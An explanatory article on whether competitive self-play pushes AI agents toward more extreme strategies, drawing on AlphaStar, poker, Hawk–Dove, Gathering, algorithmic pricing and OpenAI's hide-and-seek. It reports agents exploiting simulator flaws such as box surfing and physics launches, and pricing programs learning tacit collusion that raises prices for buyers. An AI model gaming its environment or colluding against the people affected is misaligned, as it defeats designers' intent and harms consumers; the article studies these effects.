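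The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server, compared with 84% for agents trained only to imitate people. There is also good evidence that the agents kept improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league, including a cannon rush. The league's Nash equilibrium, recalculated over time, gave little weight to older players.

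Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures how the agents would perform against a person who could play them repeatedly. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who lost 5–0 to an early version, said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

### Why reckless attacks faded, and where they probably survived

DeepMind's earlier *AlphaStar* post, from January 2019, describes how strategies changed over 14 days of training. Agents in the league first favoured "cheesy" strategies such as very quick rushes, then discarded them for others, such as building up the economy with extra workers or sacrificing two flying raiders to disrupt the opponent's workers. The raid is still an attack, but the riskiest attacks came early and then became less common.

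This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that an arms race makes play steadily more aggressive. The developers don't report how many rushes occurred at different stages. The version they describe was preliminary, played only one race, and predated the named types of exploiter. And since the agents began by imitating people, they may have learned the rushes from human players rather than through competition.

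In the later league, rushes probably survived among the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues don't report which agents rushed, so this is an inference from how the agents trained. A main agent needs a strategy that works against everyone, and a rush fails against any opponent that has learned to defend. A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so rushing works again if they cut back on early defences to grow their economies faster. The exploiter is likely to discover this because each reset returns it to a policy that imitates human players, including their rushes.

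Once the rush succeeds, a frozen copy joins the league, and the main agents have to play it until they can beat it. After that they play it less often, but it stays in the league. Suppose a main agent beats the rusher 95% of the time, then gets worse at defending until it wins only 50%. With p = 2, the rusher's weight rises a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.25, and the main agent soon has to relearn the defence. If the designers deleted the rushers instead, the main agents could safely forget how to stop them, and rushing would eventually work again.

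A league can therefore keep producing reckless attackers while its main agents play more and more soundly. Someone who counted rushes across all 900 players might well disagree with someone who watched only the main agents about whether training had made play more aggressive.

### Copying the winners

AlphaStar's league selects opponents, but its main agents never copy one another. Population-based training in the narrow sense adds this step. A learner that has fallen behind copies a better one's network and settings, then randomly alters the settings.

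Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy problem. Two numbers both start at 0.9, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares, so the best possible score is 1.2. One learner's settings let it shrink only the first number, and the other's only the second. If they train separately, they can't combine their progress, and each gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.9² = 0.39. But if one learner copies the other's numbers, and a random change to its settings then lets it shrink the number still at 0.9, its score can rise to 1.2.

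*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* itself describes the method as greedy, since copying favours whatever scores best at the moment of comparison. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that this can lower performance later in training. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate (the size of each learning step) high for much of the training, and the greedy method can produce worse networks than these schedules do. In a competitive game, greedy copying might similarly favour an attack that wins quickly over a plan that takes longer to learn, although none of these experiments tests that.

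In Capture the Flag, agents copied rewards as well as learning settings. Jaderberg and colleagues describe two levels of training. At the inner level, each agent learns to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ), where ρₜ is the scoreboard event at time t, such as tagging an opponent or capturing a flag, and w converts that event into the agent's internal reward. At the outer level, selection among the 30 agents adjusts w and the learning settings to maximise the probability that an agent's team wins. An agent could come to value tagging far more than the official points would suggest, but only if agents with that preference won more matches.

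A team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two people on maps that neither side had seen before. Agents rewarded only for winning the match learned nothing, while agents whose event rewards the researchers had tuned by hand improved but levelled off below strong human players.

The hand-tuned agents in this comparison also trained by self-play, but they lacked both varied opponents and evolving rewards. Either difference could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show what the population contributed. Competition alone wasn't enough to teach agents to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, because only agents whose networks worked at two timescales did this. The agents also learned to follow a teammate who carried the flag, but dropped this behaviour midway through training.

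### When progress is real

Whether beating the last opponent counts as progress depends on the game. Zhang and colleagues define a transitive game as one where, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule because its moves beat each other in a cycle. Most interesting games are partly transitive and partly cyclic, and David Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate the two parts in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019).

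Suppose A beats B by an average of 0.8 points, B beats C by 0.8, and C beats A by 0.2. Averaged over all three players, with each player tying against itself, A scores 0.2, B scores 0 and C scores −0.2. These averages are the transitive part, and they work like ratings. The differences between them predict that A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and A beats C by 0.4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves A ahead of B by 0.6, B ahead of C by 0.6 and C ahead of A by 0.6. This remainder is the cyclic part, which has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors but with smaller payoffs.

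In a purely transitive game, a change that helps against one opponent helps equally against all of them, so self-play makes real progress. In a purely cyclic game, every strategy averages zero, so a gain against one opponent always comes with losses against others. In the mixed example, a learner that moves from C to B to A improves at each step. But the best response to A is C, so the learner's next step beats A and returns it to the weakest of the three strategies.

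No single player is best in the cyclic part of a game, so Balduzzi and colleagues proposed comparing whole populations. The score is the expected result when each population is represented by the mixture of its players that does best against the other population's mixture. By this measure, a population of three rock players is no better than a population of one rock player, but adding a paper player helps. AlphaStar's developers used the same measure to compare leagues.

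In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues conjectured that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. The height of the top is transitive strength, and its width at each height reflects how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in loops. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. If this is right, a population needs enough variety to get a learner through the middle, after which a few good opponents should be enough. They supported the conjecture with a proof for an idealised class of games and with measurements of strategies from real games.

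How often strategies beat one another in a loop depends on which strategies one measures. In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted loops of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 200 loops involved only main agents, while about 3,000,000 included at least one exploiter. Some of this gap exists because there were more exploiters, which made up nine of the twelve agents in training. But even if only a quarter of the saved players were main agents, one in 64 groups of three would consist entirely of main agents. If main agents formed loops as often as other players, there would be tens of thousands of loops among them rather than about 200.

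So the main agents could almost be ranked from weakest to strongest, and cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, appeared when the measurements included players trained to find weaknesses. KataGo also lost to a program that loses to club players. A game can seem to have few cycles among its strongest players because nobody has yet trained the strategies that would create more.

### How coevolution fails

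Long before AlphaStar, researchers who used simulated evolution to develop programs had run into most of these difficulties. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines coevolution as a process in which at least two parts of a system adapt and each keeps changing the pressure on the other.

*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Danny Hillis, 1990) describes the best-known early success. Hillis bred sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. For lists of 16 numbers, the best network then known used 60 comparisons, and ordinary simulated evolution produced one that used 65. Hillis then let the test lists evolve too, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort. Networks that had specialised in easy lists lost their advantage, and the best evolved network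 now used 61 comparisons.

This progress is easy to verify, because a network either sorts every list or doesn't, and anyone can count its comparisons. Most competitive games have no such objective measure, so three failures can be hard to notice.

In **cycling**, the two sides keep countering each other and returning to the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Both keep adapting, and their recent results look good. The usual remedy is to train against a mixture of past opponents.

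**Forgetting** happens when a learner loses a skill because no current opponent tests it. It can happen even when strategies don't go through a full cycle, and Elo ratings alone can fail to show it. In AlphaStar's experiments, plain self-play produced agents with high Elo ratings, but their worst results against past versions were poorer than those of agents that also trained against past versions.

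If one side wins every game, both sides lose their learning signal. The losers all get the same score, so selection can't favor a near miss over a hopeless attempt, and the winners are under no pressure to improve. Matching players by skill helps, as does competitive fitness sharing, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew studied in the 1990s. In this method, the players that beat a given opponent split the credit for it, so a player that beats an opponent nobody else can beat keeps all the credit, even if it loses most of its other games.

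In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied how to measure progress in simulated creatures that chased and evaded one another. The score between the two sides can mislead, because it stays flat if pursuers and evaders improve at the same rate, and the pursuers' score may rise only because the evaders got worse. Cliff and Miller therefore tested each generation's players against opponents from earlier generations. A learner that is advancing beats all of them, whereas one that has forgotten something beats recent opponents but loses to certain old ones. If strategies are cycling, wins and losses alternate as the opponents come from further back.

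Testing against ancestors can't reveal a weakness that no ancestor exploited, so it helps to hold some opponents back from training as well. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Static Evaluation* for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats. A language model repeatedly rewrote the programs that controlled the boats. They added each new champion to the pool of test opponents and doubled the weight of whichever opponent was hardest for it to beat. With five opponents at 20% each, for example, the hardest would rise to 40% and the others fall to 15% each.

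The resulting programs won 74% of games against opponents from training and 62% against new opponents. Another method, which used the same language model but kept its test opponents fixed, won 78% against opponents from training and 34% against new ones. Testing only against familiar opponents would have made the second method look slightly better.

The growing pool may not explain the whole difference. When Li and colleagues switched it off, a combined score based on wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but they ran this test only once and the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084). The score fell further, to 0.385, when they chose champions from 3 games per opponent instead of confirming them over 20. Scores from 3 games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests, so the champions were chosen mostly by luck.

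## Does game theory predict that competing agents become more extreme?

Game theory does not predict, in general, that competitors become more extreme. Its predictions depend on the payoffs, and changing one number can turn a mostly peaceful contest into one where everybody fights. A varied pool of opponents helps a learner find strong strategies, but the payoffs determine whether those strategies are bold, cautious or cooperative.

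### Why a huge bet can be correct

Suppose two poker players are in the last round of betting, with a pot of 1. The bettor has an equal chance of holding an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and knows which it is. The caller's hand beats only the worthless one. If the bettor bets s, the caller can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot.

The bettor should always bet with the unbeatable hand, but it is harder to decide how often to bluff with the worthless one. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller folds to every bet, and the bettor wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller always calls. The bettor then wins 1 + s half the time and loses s the other half, which also averages 0.5, however big the bet is.

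In equilibrium, each player keeps the other indifferent between two choices.

1. The bettor bluffs just often enough that calling and folding are worth the same to the caller. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 1 + s with probability q and loses s with probability 1 − q, while a fold earns nothing. So q(1 + s) = (1 − q)s, which gives q = s/(1 + 2s). To reach this share, the bettor bluffs with s/(1 + s) of the worthless hands.
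2. The caller calls just often enough that a bluff is worth no more than giving up. Let c be the probability of a call. A bluff wins 1 with probability 1 − c and loses s with probability c. So 1 − c = cs, which gives c = 1/(1 + s).

The bettor therefore earns an average of 0 with worthless hands. With unbeatable hands, the bettor wins the pot of 1, plus s whenever the caller calls, for an average of 1 + s/(1 + s) = (1 + 2s)/(1 + s). Each kind of hand comes up half the time, so the bettor's equilibrium value is (1 + 2s)/(2(1 + s)).

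| Bet s, in pots | Worthless hands that bluff | Bets that the caller calls | Bettor's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 0.98 |

The value keeps rising with the bet size s, so the bettor should bet as much as the rules allow. This strategy is extreme but stable. Once both players have adopted it, neither can gain by changing, so the next round of training won't make it more extreme. In a full game of poker, the opponent sometimes holds the better hand, which makes very large bets far riskier, so a good player makes them only in certain situations.

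### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Libratus trained by playing simulated hands against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total for each action, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than its current strategy. Suppose that in one situation betting would have earned 3 and not betting would have earned 1, and the program currently does each half the time, for an average of 2. The regret for betting rises by 1 and the regret for not betting falls by 1, so the program bets more often in that situation in future. As in fictitious play, the average strategy over all the simulated hands approaches equilibrium.

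The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified version with a limited choice of bet sizes. They took most of the sizes from bets that earlier poker programs commonly made, and self-play determined how often Libratus used each one.

When an opponent bet an unexpected amount late in a hand, Libratus recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand to include that amount. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that this method was less exploitable than rounding the bet to the nearest size already in its strategy. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Libratus was developed, the program also analyzed the professionals' bet sizes during the match to find weaknesses in its own strategy, instead of looking for mistakes in theirs. It adapted by trying to move closer to equilibrium rather than by answering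 bold bets with bolder ones.

Professional poker players found Libratus's bets startling. In a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anywhere from a tenth of the pot to twenty times its size. Asked whether the program was aggressive, they said it was risk-neutral and seemed more passive than humans in some spots and far more aggressive in others.

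Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote a later interview in which Brown recalled bets of around $10,000 into pots of $100 or $200. Those bets would be at least fifty times the pot, well above the range he and Sandholm gave in 2017, so his recalled figures are probably imprecise. Brown also said that strong players had long avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players who go all-in for no reason. In the small game above, bluffing every time would indeed be bad play. Large bets became much more popular in high-stakes poker after the match, which suggests that professionals came to see them as sound.

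Of the four features of aggression, these bets best fit high-risk attack, because they make the results of single hands vary widely. Dharna and colleagues suggest a general reason why such play looks reckless: reinforcement learning favours whatever earns most on average, while people often give extra weight to the worst outcome. If so, a program could look reckless to experts from its first competent game onward without becoming more aggressive.

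### What happens when fighting is cheap

Hawk–Dove is a game about how often to fight, and it goes back to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price on conflict between animals. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and retreat from hawks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are as follows.

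| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 0.4. If 60% of the animals are hawks, hawks average −0.2 and doves 0.8, so fighting declines. If only 20% are hawks, hawks average 2.6 and doves 1.6, so fighting spreads. The population therefore settles where 40% of the animals are hawks, or where each animal fights 40% of the time. In general, the stable share is V/C, as long as C is greater than V.

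| Injury cost C, with V = 4 | Stable share of fighting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 2 |

When the harm from an injury (C) is no greater than the value of the resource (V), a hawk does at least as well as a dove against every opponent, and all the animals fight. Reducing C from 10 to 4 leaves the animals worse off because they fight much more often.

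For a learning agent, C is the amount that an injury subtracts from its reward. If a simulator lets agents ram each other and the reward ignores the damage, C is 0, and the theory predicts that they will all fight, however serious the damage would be in real life. The designers might not notice this from the scores, because at C = 0 the agents score as much by fighting as they would by sharing. Designers of racing agents raise C when they penalise collisions, but in this model all the agents still fight if the penalty is smaller than the prize.

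This result can be explained without an arms race. When C is below V, fighting is the best response to both hawks and doves, so an agent trained against opponents that never learn would also end up fighting. Fighting also can't increase indefinitely, since the share of hawks can't exceed 100%.

### One agent goes straight, the other yields

When the same two players meet every time, Hawk–Dove has another kind of equilibrium, in which one always fights and the other always yields, so neither gets hurt. With V = 4 and C = 10, the fighter earns 4 and the yielder 0. Neither has a reason to change, because the yielder would average −3 if it fought back, and the fighter would earn only 2 if it became a dove.

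In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found that learning agents settled into roles like these. They placed two agents at the edges of a 64 × 64 grid and rewarded each for reaching the opposite side. Each agent received a small penalty for every moment it took and a large one for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side. In one version the agents started face to face, and in another their paths crossed at right angles.

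The two agents learned different strategies despite having the same task and the same kind of neural network. One went straight to its target, while the other stepped aside when they met head-on or waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed. An agent earned the most by going straight while the other gave way, somewhat less by giving way, and by far the least in a collision. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

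The straight-going agent that Reddi and Vinnicombe call aggressive shows the four features weakly at best. It briefly delays the other agent, and the risk of a collision is small once the other has learned to yield. They don't say how many times they repeated the training, so it's hard to tell how reliably the agents split into two roles. It's also unclear how the agents would behave with new partners. Two straight-going agents from separate runs might well collide, much as Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents did badly with partners they hadn't trained with.

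### Scarce apples and the "highly aggressive" agents

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind experiment that trained two agents at once, each with its own network, in a game called Gathering. Both agents can sometimes gain by holding back. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so attacking benefits an agent only because it then has the apples to itself.

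The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when hits removed a rival for longer. When apples were plentiful enough, an agent couldn't collect them all even on its own, so it had no reason to attack.

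Leibo and colleagues describe longer removals as a higher cost of conflict. A higher cost reduced fighting in Hawk–Dove but increased it here. A hawk risks being injured itself, whereas an agent that hits its rival first loses almost nothing and can collect more apples the longer the rival is away.

The researchers matched peaceful agents from the easy settings with aggressive ones from the harsh settings and recorded their scores to find out what kind of game the agents were playing. Most of the results that formed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent scored higher by attacking a peaceful rival, because it could then take all the apples. It also scored higher by being aggressive against another aggressive agent, because the two took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an attacker never got that time.

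Larger neural networks also made the agents more aggressive in Gathering, but they made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in the same paper. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together at the capture. Wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often. The researchers attribute both results to the larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

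Press accounts of "highly aggressive" AI need several corrections. In the paper, the phrase means that an agent used its beam often. The agents were small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units each in the standard version, and they were collecting apples, not trying to hurt anyone. They became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a beam hit removed an agent for a long time, and stayed fairly peaceful otherwise.

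The experiments offer some support for the idea that aggression grows with training. Most differences between settings appeared early and then persisted, but when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. However, the experiments did not include a non-learning rival, so the rise could simply reflect better aim.

### Why rivals may stop fighting

Defecting is always the best response in a single prisoner's dilemma, but that can change when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose both earn 3 a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now earns 4, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth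 at least as much if γ is at least 1/3.

But constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Theory therefore allows both cooperation and permanent conflict, and which one results can depend on how the agents learn. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents that learned independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its opponent learns, instead discovered tit-for-tat, cooperating first and defecting only after the other player had. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, also learned to influence their opponents, but one strategy they found was a form of extortion, so anticipating an opponent's learning doesn't always lead to fair play.

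Two shops competing on price would both profit from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each based its choice only on the prices from the previous round. A program had to learn by trial and error the value of 15 possible replies to each of 225 price pairs, or 3,375 values in all. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

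The researchers measured profit gain, which is 0% if the programs earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. The programs had learned to keep prices high instead of competing for customers.

High prices alone don't prove cooperation, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, from 1.78 to about 1.54 in a typical case, and most of these price wars ended within 5 to 7 rounds, with both programs back at high prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, and in more than 95% of cases the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off overall.

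Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment effective. Programs with no memory learned to price almost competitively. When future profits were heavily discounted (γ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could come from the limited choice of prices. More competitors also made cooperation harder, though the gain was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

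Patience had the opposite effect in Gathering, where agents that cared more about the future attacked more readily. The reward for an attack comes later, when the attacker has the apples to itself, whereas undercutting in the pricing game brings an immediate reward and a later punishment. The Gathering agents also chose their actions based only on their current view, with no record of who had fired earlier, so they would have had difficulty learning the kind of delayed punishment that kept prices high.

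The sellers cooperated at the buyers' expense, so cooperation among AI agents isn't always good for people. The cooperation was also fragile, because when the researchers paired each program with a partner from another session, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered quite quickly as the new partners learned. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on strategies, and the market was much simpler than a real one. The experiment is good evidence that competing learners can discover cooperation by themselves, but much weaker evidence about how often real pricing software does.

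### When to expect escalation, stability or cooperation

Theory predicts escalation when the best response to an attack is always a slightly stronger one. Suppose two agents choose how much to spend on a contest. The higher spender wins a prize worth 4, and both lose what they spend. If one spends 1, the other should spend slightly more, and the same reasoning pushes spending higher each round. But once one agent spends 4, outspending it costs more than the prize is worth. The best response is then to spend nothing, and spending starts rising again from a low level. Someone who observed only the rising phase might wrongly conclude that escalation would continue forever.

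If agents lose nothing by spending more, the collapse never happens, and both spend as much as the rules or the simulator allow. Language models competing for customers would be in much the same position if exaggeration won sales and nobody penalised it.

In two-player zero-sum games with a fixed set of moves, such as poker, the rules fix the equilibrium value, so more training can't raise it. If the learning method approaches equilibrium instead of cycling, the players' strategies should settle, though they may include some very bold moves. In a large population playing Hawk–Dove, the share of players who fight settles at V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from injury, if C is greater than V.

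Cooperation is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. In general-sum games it becomes possible when the same agents meet repeatedly, remember what happened, care enough about the future and can punish one another. Even then it isn't guaranteed, since agents that have learned to expect an attack may never find out that their rival would have cooperated.

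## Which agents in simulated games learned more extreme strategies?

Poker's rules list every legal move, which is one reason researchers can prove that play stabilizes. The designers of a simulated physical world specify how objects move and collide, but they don't list everything agents can do with those objects, so agents may find uses nobody planned. Simulated worlds are therefore a good place to test whether competition keeps producing more extreme strategies.

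### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented case, a hide-and-seek experiment at the AI company OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

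A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other scoring rule is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

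The agents trained by self-play and went through six phases.

| Phase | New strategy | Games played, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
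| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The last number comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from the paper.

The fifth strategy, which Baker and colleagues called "box surfing", relies on a quirk of the simulator. Agents move by applying a force to themselves and can do so even when they aren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box can grab it and travel with it. The researchers had expected phase 4 to be the last, and they describe surfing as one way the agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment.

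Phase 5 clearly shows one of the four features of aggression, the exploitation of flaws. Phase 6 doesn't, because the hiders responded to the exploit by locking boxes, an ordinary move they had used since phase 2. They prepared more carefully rather than finding a bigger exploit, and this worked only partly because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. The other three features hardly appear. A hider loses points when a seeker spots it but suffers no harm, and nothing in the six phases looks like a gamble.

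### Why the flaw came late

To surf, a seeker has to bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and steer. An agent will rarely do all this by chance, and when it does, it will learn to repeat it only if the result is better than what it already achieves.

A simulator flaw that was barely worth using becomes valuable once good defence has blocked the ordinary routes. Suppose seekers get into 60% of shelters with an ordinary ramp and would get into 65% by surfing. Surfing then gains them only 5 percentage points. If the hiders lock the ramps away and the ordinary method works just 5% of the time, surfing gains 60 points. The reward for discovering it is now twelve times as large, although neither the trick nor the simulator has changed.

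The timing fits this explanation. The hiders needed about 10 million games to counter the ramps, while the seekers needed about 270 million to counter the locked ramps. But the seekers may simply have needed that much practice with boxes. To test this, one could train one group of new seekers against hiders frozen at phase 4, and a second group for just as long against hiders frozen at phase 2, who leave the ramps free. If only the first group learned to surf, strong defence would be the cause. An arms race would then be only one way to produce strong defence, because the hiders in this test never adapt. Baker and colleagues report no such comparison.

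Agents also found flaws that took little preparation to exploit. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several from OpenAI's announcement. When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Other hiders exploited the contact physics to remove the ramps from play, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI says agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

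### How far the escalation went

The number of phases depended on the arena. The agents went through all six with random layouts, but only four without walls. When the researchers also used single-agent teams, one fixed set of boxes and fixed starting positions, the agents reached only two. Runs that learned from smaller batches of experience never reached phase 4. Baker and colleagues think six is probably the limit in this environment, which suggests the arms race ended because the agents had no useful new strategies left to find.

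Later phases improved some of the agents' skills but not others. The researchers retrained agents from each phase on five other tasks. Memory for places improved as the phases went on, but agents from phase 1, which had never used a tool, learned the building tasks about as well as agents from later phases.

A variant of the game produced the most hostile-looking behaviour. Seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost a point for each one the seekers gained. During the preparation period, two hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner, and then the team walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

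In a playground, shoving the child who is still counting would break the norms of the game. It is harder to argue that the hiders did more harm than winning required, because they had to keep the seekers away from the food, and trapping them did that. To show that the harm was excessive, one would need to find a strategy that protects the food equally well without the shoving, and the fort that the researchers had hoped for never appeared.

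### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

OpenAI had already trained agents to fight with simulated bodies. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had agents with humanoid or four-legged "ant" bodies compete against each other in four contests.

| Contest | How an agent wins | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | reach the far side first | ants blocked their rivals and toppled them with their legs; humanoids tried to avoid each other and ran |
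| You Shall Not Pass | get past a blocker, or stop the runner and stay upright | the blocker raised a hand, and the runner eventually ducked |
| Sumo | knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | humanoids struck with their heads; in another run one charged and the other stepped aside at the edge |
| Kick and Defend | score a goal, or prevent one | the kicker feinted left and right; the goalkeeper blocked with hands and legs |

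In Sumo, a win was worth +1000 points, a loss was worth −1000, and a draw gave both agents −1000. This reward encourages high-risk attacks, such as charging near the edge of the ring, where the charger may fall out. Suppose an agent expects a draw, and a reckless charge would win one time in ten and lose otherwise. The charge is worth 0.1 × 1000 − 0.9 × 1000 = −800 on average, which is better than −1000. An agent that expects a draw can't lower its score by attacking, even if its opponent never learns.

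Early in training, the agents also got extra rewards for basic skills such as standing, along with a small penalty for hard impacts. These faded to zero over about the first 10–15% of training. After that, a collision affected an agent's reward only by changing its chances of winning. In terms of the Hawk–Dove game, the penalty for injury was close to zero.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the early rewards throughout. In Sumo, these agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and they usually lost to agents that hadn't kept those rewards. Both groups trained against opponents that were also learning, so competition alone can't explain why only one group learned to fight. The difference came from the rewards, but the early rewards had several parts, and the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

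Some of the Sumo agent's apparent aggression is better balance. The researchers exposed the agent to simulated wind, with no opponent present, and compared it with an agent trained only to walk. In the weakest wind, the Sumo agent stayed upright for an average of 372 steps and the walker for 179.

### Fitted to one opponent

When agents trained only against the newest version of their opponent, one often got ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from older versions. They tested several ranges of versions in Sumo by having the resulting agents play one another.

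| Opponents during training | Humanoid's average win rate | Ant's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| newest version only | 25% | 34% |
| most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| all versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against very early versions of the humanoid probably helped little, because an untrained humanoid falls over by itself. An untrained ant, by contrast, stays on its feet and is still an obstacle in a small ring.

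Training against older opponents didn't completely solve the problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports that after very long training, agents adapted to their particular opponents' habits and failed against new opponents with different characteristics. The researchers then trained three policies together, drawing opponents from past and present versions of all three. This made the humanoids clearly stronger than those trained alone but had little effect on the ants.

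Agents can overfit to the partner they train against, which makes a striking tactic harder to interpret. Different random starting points often led to different behaviour, so the head-butting in one run may be a habit that worked against one partner rather than a stage that competition generally produces. Bansal and colleagues mostly describe the agents' final behaviour, and rarely the order in which they learned it.

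### OpenAI Five grew less reckless

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the style of one system, OpenAI Five, changed. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and a game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five trained over ten months, playing 80% of its games against its newest version and 20% against older ones.

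In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and it won about 99% of the rest. OpenAI ran the public games partly to test whether creative players could consistently exploit the system. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, winning 42 games in total.

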